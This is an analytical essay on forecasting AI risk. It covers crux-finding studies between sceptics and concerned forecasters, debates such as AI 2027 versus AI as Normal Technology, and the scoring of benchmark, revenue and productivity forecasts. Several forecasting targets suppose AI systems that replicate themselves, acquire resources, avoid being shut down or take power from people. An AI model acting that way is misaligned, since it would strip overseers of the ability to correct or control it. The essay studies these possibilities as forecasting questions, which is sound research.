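Maria and Jack each expect the test to move the other's estimate, but neither can expect their own to rise or fall on average. Maria's possible later estimates average 20%, the same as her current one. She thinks the test has a 40% chance of alarming Jack, so she expects his estimate to rise from 0.12% to 0.44% on average. Jack thinks the test will probably find nothing, so he expects her estimate to fall to 16.5% on average.

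With the compromise weight of 15.8%, the gap shrinks by 2.5 points, or 13%. On FRI's logarithmic measure it shrinks by 17%, because that measure is more sensitive to changes in very small probabilities. If the test finds the dangerous ability, the gap in points grows from 19.88 to 25, but the logarithmic disagreement falls from 1.06 to 0.89 nats, since Jack's estimate has risen eightfold. Organisers who report that a target would bring people closer should say which measure they used.

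The adversarial collaboration's best target for reducing disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the target's effect on each of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the middle-ranked pair, "Yael" put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and "Blake" put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points.

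| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the METR finding | 31.5% | 15% |
| Risk with the finding | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Risk without it | 19.4% | 0.196% |

The logarithmic disagreement falls by 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues express as 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Weighting the plain gaps instead gives a reduction of about 1.0 point. The gap hardly shrinks under Yael's probabilities, because Blake's estimate would barely change either way, but it shrinks by 1.8 points under Blake's. Nearly all the expected convergence comes from Blake's belief that METR will probably find nothing and that Yael will then worry less.

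### What would change each group's mind

The METR target was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting a ten-minute and a one-hour version of the question together. No other target was best for more than seven. But the questions that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. (Alignment, in the table, means getting AI systems to act as people intend.)

| Event by 2030 | Median chance, concerned / sceptics | Uncertainty removed, concerned | Uncertainty removed, sceptics |
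|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 2.04% | below 0.01% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the AI risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
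| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% / 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusted. Participants probably meant that a respected peer who became much more or less worried would likely have seen evidence that would persuade them too, not that they would simply copy that peer. Because such targets depend on whom each group trusts, they are poor at settling an argument. Seven of the nine sceptics who forecast the target about alignment researchers would ignore the result, and it was the target most likely to push the groups further apart.

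Questions about economic growth and solved mathematics problems are of little use in resolving the dispute about AI catastrophe, though both are popular subjects for AI forecasts and LEAP's experts disagree strongly about the Millennium Prize Problems. If AI solved a famous mathematics problem, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, compared with about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic's estimate would barely change.

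Some events would alarm the sceptics but make poor cruxes because they seem unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave that only about a 0.2% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. They are worth monitoring, but an organiser who wants to learn something by 2030 can't rely on them.

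The sceptics also think the METR finding is unlikely, which reduces its value to them. When Rosenberg and colleagues used the concerned group's probabilities for the finding instead, the median value of information for sceptics was about 120 times higher. The concerned group therefore expects the sceptics to learn far more from METR than the sceptics themselves expect. Because the two groups disagree about how likely the finding is, both should be willing to bet on it.

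### Why targets for 2030 explain so little

Learning the answer to their own most informative question would remove a median of 5.3% of uncertainty for participants in the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics, so most of the dispute would remain. Better questions may exist, but the Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree a lot are unlikely to find one question that would largely settle the matter, because if they could, they would probably disagree less already.

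An organiser can't add up the effects of several cruxes, because related targets partly repeat the same evidence. FRI didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several events at once, so it can't tell how much several surprises together would change anyone's mind.

Much of the disagreement concerns the period after 2030. Both groups gave AI about a 90% chance of exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics pointed to a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the chance that society would decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

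The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause a very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The median forecast was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The medians were 35% and 7.6% for the period before 2100, and 1% and 20% for the eight centuries after 2200. Targets for 2030 can do little to test forecasts about events after 2200.

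People who disagree about whether an event will happen can also disagree about what it would mean. Participants estimated the probability that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The median was 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic's forecast was below every concerned participant's. This is an excellent target if judged by how far the forecasts diverge. But ten participants thought that such growth would increase the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would reduce it, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI must be under control if the economy was growing so fast, while others took the growth as evidence of dangerously powerful systems. A clear result would therefore leave them arguing about its meaning, and FRI's measure suggests that they would end up further apart.

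The sceptics and the concerned group also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps could predict much about a complicated world, and wanted evidence of AI actually behaving dangerously. The concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to an unprecedented technology. One reader of FRI's summary suggested that this difference might follow from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

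### Can people forecast their own changes of mind?

All these calculations assume that people know how they would react to news, which Rosenberg and colleagues found reason to doubt. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two growing AI disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%. After more thought, they treated the disasters as mildly reassuring rather than alarming, perhaps because a disaster that people survive could provoke a strong response.

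Several concerned participants said that new policies would hardly change their estimates, but then lowered those estimates during the project because policymakers were paying attention. FRI discarded 13 sets of answers, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent. Each group had only 11 people, so most of the rankings could easily have been different with other participants.

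Conditional questions can also be ambiguous. "What is the risk if the US requires safety tests?" could mean "How much would the tests help?" or "How dangerous is a world in which the government has decided it needs them?" Someone might think the tests would reduce the risk but see the law as a sign of trouble. Most participants seem to have answered in the second, broader sense, which is appropriate for a crux but can't be used to judge the policy. An organiser should say which sense they mean and ask directly for the risk both with and without the event.

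A search for cruxes requires many conditional forecasts, which AI systems could in principle supply. But according to reports in late 2026, AI forecasters are still worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, so for now their answers are a doubtful substitute for asking the people who disagree.

### Building questions from interviews

Bringing opponents together for eight weeks is expensive. FRI also tried interviewing people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 interviews, 21 with experts on AI or existential risk and three with superforecasters.

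A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would make a later outcome more or less likely. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that someone has been vaccinated might halve the estimated chance that they are infected with a disease, and learning that they have also been exposed might then multiply it by 3.5. For AI, the final outcome was human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000 with AI as a direct cause.

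Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee estimated the risk of extinction and then named an event by about 2030 that would noticeably change that estimate. The event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, which ruled out dramatic but unlikely disasters. Assuming it had happened, the interviewee looked for a further sign by about 2050, and then another by 2070. FRI's staff later turned the ideas into 75 forecasting targets with full resolution rules, adjusting thresholds that would have made the answer nearly certain. This meant experts didn't have to spend their hour on the details of the rules.

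One expert's worry about AI gradually taking power from people was turned into a specific forecasting target. It resolves as "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing assets in a way that affects at least 1% of the population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of their interview targets with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities. Nine of the 13 interview targets were more informative about extinction than any of the platform questions. Among targets for 2030, the interview targets were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference. For 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could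 be due to chance.

The best interview target, which concerned AI causing many deaths and a weak response to them, reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by 6.3% on average. The target about AI taking power reduced it by 3.6%, and one about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, reduced it by 1.7%. The best platform question reduced it by 0.28%. Another, a well-known bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation, reduced it by 0.27%.

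The comparison shows that popularity is a poor way to find cruxes. It doesn't show that the platform questions were bad, since users hadn't chosen them to shed light on extinction. The platforms had proportionally more questions about how fast AI would advance, while the interviews produced more about alignment and actual harm.

The exact multiples deserve little weight because superforecasters made some of the forecasts in under a minute, and with eight people, one unusual answer can greatly change an average. The ratings also came from a group sceptical about extinction. Experts, who were mostly more worried, seemed to care more about alignment, as the concerned group had in the adversarial collaboration. An organiser who used only the superforecasters' ratings might therefore pick questions that wouldn't change the experts' minds.

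McCaslin and colleagues recommend a cheaper version with shorter interviews that each produce only one or two finished targets. They also suggest using language models to help write and filter the questions. An organiser who does this should still have both sides rate the resulting questions.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano's mathematics forecast

Even two people who have studied each other's views for years can struggle to find a question whose answer would change either one's mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, both consider advanced AI very dangerous. Christiano expects its effects to build up over several years and visibly change the economy before AI could take control. Yudkowsky thinks AI could become overwhelmingly powerful suddenly, with little visible effect on the economy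 beforehand.

In a public debate in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for near-term events to bet on and found few. Yudkowsky's theory was mainly about the last stage of AI development and implied little about the years before it, so steady progress until then would have been compatible with both views.

One question they did find was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The contest's graders had marked Google DeepMind's answers, and former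 medallists had marked OpenAI's.

The AI gold medal favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1. If Yudkowsky's forecast is taken as exactly 16% and Christiano's as exactly 8%, the lack of a gold medal would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. With those forecasts, it would take about 87 independent targets to reach 20 to 1 if Yudkowsky's probabilities were right. Neither man had expected a gold medal, so the result is also evidence that both underestimated progress in mathematics.

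The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI will take off suddenly. Google DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold in 2024, so the gold medal a year later could be the next step in fast but fairly steady progress. Christiano could have misjudged the date and still been right about the overall pattern. To count as a crux, the target would have needed a stronger link to the larger question, and both men would have needed to say beforehand how a medal would change their views on a sudden takeoff.

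### What would separate AI 2027 from AI as Normal Technology

A more recent attempt involved two widely read works from April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Its authors have since graded its early predictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

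In July 2025, people from both sides met for a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. In November, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues instead published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of what both sides believed.

They all thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still fail in late 2029 at simple errands such as booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. None of them expected "strong AGI" before 2029, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI arrives, they expected AI to be a normal technology that spreads through the economy fairly gradually.

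Both sides also considered alignment unsolved, opposed giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems, and wanted more transparency and independent audits. They thought rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

Much of the agreement about the future depends on words like "possible" and "probably". Unless each author gives probabilities, readers can't tell how close the authors' views are.

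Where the statement describes differences, most of them concern later dates or what would follow from a given advance:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and not by scaling up models in a laboratory |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to automation | They can rise without making real jobs easy to automate |
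| When will AI handle everyday tasks reliably? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | A shortage of real-world data and other outside limits may hold it back |

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI repeatedly improves itself. Both are cruxes, but the first could take ten years to resolve.

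A question about reliability might be answered sooner. An organiser could ask whether, by the end of 2030, an AI agent will book the right flight on ordinary websites in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. Many people who expect rapid progress think agents could remain too unreliable for this into the 2030s, so suppose their side says 40% and the other side says 10%. A success would favour the first side by 4 to 1, while a failure would favour the second by only 1.5 to 1.

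That target would still not test what happens when AI does most of the research. A reader of the joint statement asked about a middle case, in which AI handles 60–70% of research tasks by 2027 but people still have to supply the new ideas. The reader wanted to know whether this would be enough to start the acceleration in *AI 2027*, or whether research would remain a normal activity with better tools. An organiser could turn this into a conditional target by asking how fast a broad capability index will rise in the two years after independent evaluators confirm that AI does two thirds of a leading company's research tasks. If *AI 2027* predicts a sharp acceleration at that level and Narayanan and Kapoor don't, the target could distinguish between their views before strong AGI exists. If both sides expect the acceleration only after AI takes over the remaining third, the target will need a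 higher threshold and will probably take longer to resolve.

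## Scoring the forecasts and reading the result

Many of the cruxes in the dispute about AI risk won't resolve before 2030, but dozens of simpler targets already have. Most forecasters expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, and in the oldest set of forecasts superforecasters were further off than experts. AI companies' revenue also grew much faster than forecasters expected. But public concern about AI grew more slowly than they expected, and the large effects on jobs and economic growth that some people predicted have not appeared.

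### Benchmark scores

The oldest forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in 2022. Between June and October of that year, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and other subjects. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

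Four of them were about tests of AI. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how probable each group had considered the results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Date | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
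|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 2024 | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 2024 | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 2024 | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, the experts' average log score is −1.55 and the superforecasters' is −2.60. Both are worse than −0.69, the score for answering 50% every time.

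Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group in the tournament from the least accurate. On climate technology, the experts' greater optimism made their forecasts less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air that year, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the result was 0.01 million. Always preferring the experts' view of new technology would have improved accuracy on AI but reduced it on climate.

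LEAP began three years later, and its panelists also seem to have expected too little from AI on these benchmarks:

| LEAP target | Median forecasts | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on the hardest problems, 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, shortly after the survey closed on December 20, 2025 |
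| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours, public 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, 2026 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from Todd, who reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026. If it stands, AI passed the median expert's forecast more than four years early. But Epoch AI published a corrected set of problems in June, and FRI's rules require the original ones, so FRI may still have to decide which score counts.

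The LiveCodeBench Pro result is based on only 15 problems, according to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. A score of 33% therefore means that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, while the median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The reader also said that earlier models had solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those AI could already solve. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The two scores conflict, but the median forecast was too low by either one.

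The Forecasting Research Institute's time-horizon target is still open. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months after the Mythos preview's result in May, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of the year, almost twice the experts' forecast.

Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 attracted people who expected unusually fast progress, and their median forecasts for the end of that year were fairly accurate. Epoch AI also reports how often the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the outcome, which should be about 80% of the time if the forecasters are well calibrated.

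| Benchmark | Best score when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome, end of 2025 | Intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |

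Two rows have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Some outcomes are also inexact. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks, and untested newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch raised the outcome from 66% to 73% after first publishing it.

The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen forecasters and found two likely causes. Some relied on a general sense that the test was hard and didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected companies to avoid publicizing high scores, since a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected companies to train specifically for the test and scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, and their forecast was seven points too high.

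### Unsolved mathematics

The forecasts about original mathematics may turn out worst. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

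Mathematicians have not yet validated that proof, which Todd thinks could take several years. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of further results. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. An organiser therefore has to treat the three kinds of success differently:

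| Claimed result | Date | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | Complete: contest graders or former medallists marked the answers |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | Awaiting validation |
| Hundreds of other open problems | October 2026 | Many have proofs that a computer can check, and the others await review |

If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027, so his Brier score would be 0.86. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many of LEAP's slow forecasters relied on the same distinction, so a confirmed proof would count against their reasoning as well as their forecasts. If the proof fails, the researchers' forecast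 for the Millennium problems remains untested.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt may deserve credit, but we can learn little about a forecaster from one bold success unless we also count the bold predictions that failed. Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed, and the median LEAP expert still puts AGI in 2050.

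### Revenue, use and public concern

Outside the benchmarks, forecasters made large errors in both directions:

| Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest median) | $30.4 billion |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (most LEAP forecasters) | 5.7% |
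| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% (AI Digest median) | About 0.6% |

The AI Digest forecasters did worst on revenue, where only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome. Although they were enthusiastic about fast AI progress, many had extrapolated revenue growth of two or three times a year, and revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

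The forecast for AI-assisted work looks too low, possibly because FRI showed its panelists too low a baseline. They saw a share of 2%, so a forecast of 4% meant that it would double. From FRI's corrected baseline of 4.1%, the share grew by only about 40%, which is slower than the panelists had expected. The outcome is also within the range of estimates behind that baseline, so the share may not have grown at all.

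Forecasters expected more public concern about AI than there was. Some AI Digest respondents thought job losses and safety worries would cause a sudden rise in concern during 2025. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and that none have appeared. This counts against anyone who predicted an early upheaval, but it does little to distinguish between forecasts of fast and slow AI progress, because most forecasters in both groups expected no large effects yet. Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% in one to five years, so his warning can't be proved wrong until 2030.

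The AI Digest's forecasters did no better than chance on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median probabilities were 60% that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The average Brier score for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A model could reach "high" on the third rating by inventing new threats or by giving people with basic training a lot of help in creating known ones. Many forecasters had argued that AI would struggle to do the first, and they didn't expect it to do the second. Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong about the second.

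An older tournament produced a similar split. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus, which found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him. Revenue is the important exception, since customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful.

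### Developers who expected to work faster

High expectations of AI proved wrong in a trial by METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on 16 developers who worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large software projects they already knew well. They described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. Before this assignment, the developers forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

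The trial had only 16 participants, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The trial also provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not be true, and considered it much safer to conclude that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Even after finishing their tasks, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster.

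METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Period | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
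| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The confidence intervals for both later results include zero, and METR thinks both results probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble recording how long a task took.

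METR now believes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The developers' original forecast of a 24% time saving lies well inside the new interval for the ten who returned, so they may have been wrong about early 2025 and roughly right about the end of the year. Respondents to METR's later survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, but the first trial gave reason to doubt such self-assessments.

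### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* is harder to score than a survey because it describes one possible course of events without giving probabilities. Todd points out that this was its authors' most likely scenario, which can come earlier than their median forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore measures how fast real events are progressing relative to the scenario. If events take 20 months to reach a point that the scenario placed 13 months after publication, their pace is 13/20, or 65%.

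That was roughly the overall result at the end of 2025. At this pace, an event the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen after about 32 months, in December 2027. The scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027, would last until mid-2029.

The single figure combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The pace for time horizons was either 104% or 66%, because the graph the authors originally published contained an error and didn't match their model. The authors also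 judged that most of the events the scenario described were on schedule, including the arrival of AI agents that were impressive but unreliable.

The averaging method also affects the result. The authors first averaged within categories, such as revenue and computing power, and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the first method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Their choice is reasonable, but a critic and a supporter could each use a respectable method and report figures 20 points apart.

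In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The increase doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the project had also dropped some old predictions, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 benchmark scores and mostly accurate ones about computing. By then the scenario's worst quantitative miss was its forecast of public concern about AI. Its revenue forecast was also too low, since Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September 2026, and the scenario had forecast $38 billion for the leading company at that point.

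The grade for how much AI speeds up research may be too harsh. The forecasters said that their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, made before METR published its trial, was too high. By the end of the year, the actual speed-up had risen to about that estimate, so it grew during 2025 even though the grade showed little progress.

### Ten benchmark results are not ten tests

Experts gave each of the four AI results in the 2022 tournament a higher probability than superforecasters did. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

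But a general improvement in language models would raise all four scores at once. If the correlation between the scores is 0.5, the four results provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and the evidence in the experts' favour falls to about 5 to 1. At a correlation of 0.8, it falls to between 3 and 4 to 1. That is still too weak a reason for an organiser to stop listening to superforecasters.

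The correlation extends across surveys. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and that his own forecasts often fell between the two. The faster trend continued. Anyone who expected that would have forecast FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons well, so the three successes mostly test one belief. We can't tell from them whether the person will notice when the trend ends.

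Todd made a second mistake that affected several forecasts. He hadn't fully appreciated that when capability grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first step and expects the next one to add two more points will be too slow on every young benchmark. (The doubling has to stop as scores approach their ceiling, which is where the AI Digest's forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified.)

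Having many forecasters also doesn't provide many tests of calibration. The AI Digest received 111 usable intervals for revenue, but there was only one outcome to score them against. If revenue had grown threefold, most of the intervals would probably have contained the result, and the same people would have looked well calibrated.

An organiser who doesn't compare forecasters with simple rules may mistake a good score for insight when a rule could have matched it. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat either an algorithm that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that it beat the no-change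 algorithm, and none that it beat the trend algorithm.

A ranking should also compare people who had the same information. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st in the AI Digest's survey, but according to the AI Futures Project he was eighth among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. Most of the other respondents had seen OpenAI's new scores when they answered.

### Choosing which targets to count

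A reviewer who picks targets after the results are known can make either side look better. Suppose forecasters who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress are equally skilled, so each of ten independent targets is equally likely to favour either side. There is a 62% chance that at least five will favour the fast side. A reviewer who wrote about only five of those would give the fast side a perfect record, even though it was no more skilled than the slow side.

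This worry applies to Todd's review. He discusses about half a dozen of LEAP's targets, while the first three waves alone had more than a dozen questions. He was also on the panel, and in March 2025 he published an essay arguing that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated progress makes that essay look better. But he also lists his own misses, including the 7% for mathematics, and warns that his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

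Some of his own results are hard to check. He writes that he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about January 1 of 2026, 2028 and 2031. If he meant January 1, 2026, when the score was 41%, he missed by nine points. If he meant the end of 2026, the score is already more than 60 points above his forecast.

His verdict on company leaders also depends on a generous rule. He finds them only a little too optimistic, and suggests that whatever they predicted for six months ahead would happen in six to 18 months, so a forecast can take up to three times as long as promised. In January 2025, Amodei claimed that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Extending that forecast in the same proportion would allow any date up to about 2034, which many people whom Amodei would consider sceptics could accept.

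Scoring forecasts before their deadline favors the forecasters who expected fast progress, even if the reviewer is honest. Suppose ten targets ask whether AI will reach some level by the end of 2030, and AI reaches five of the levels in 2026 and never reaches the others. A reviewer at the end of 2026 would count five successes for the fast forecasters and none for the slow ones, who can't be proved right until the deadline. LEAP's targets for FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems work this way. The AI Digest's survey avoids the problem because nearly all its targets fell due on the same day and Epoch reported every one, including the question that OpenAI's rule change had made impossible to resolve.

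The person who resolves the targets can have a stake as well. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made the resolution decisions for the AI Digest's survey and chose its scoring method. He kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project competed under their names, and two of them finished 10th and 16th out of 413. The organisers published the reasons for each resolution, which lets outsiders check the decisions.

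### Short-run accuracy and long-run questions

FRI hoped that short-run accuracy would help identify whose estimates of existential risk deserve more trust, but so far it hasn't. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

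This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because luck strongly affects anyone's score over 38 questions. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variance in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear in the data as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), and a study of 169 people would detect that only about half the time. Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI. Still, neither side can use the tournament to claim that better forecasters share its view of the risk.

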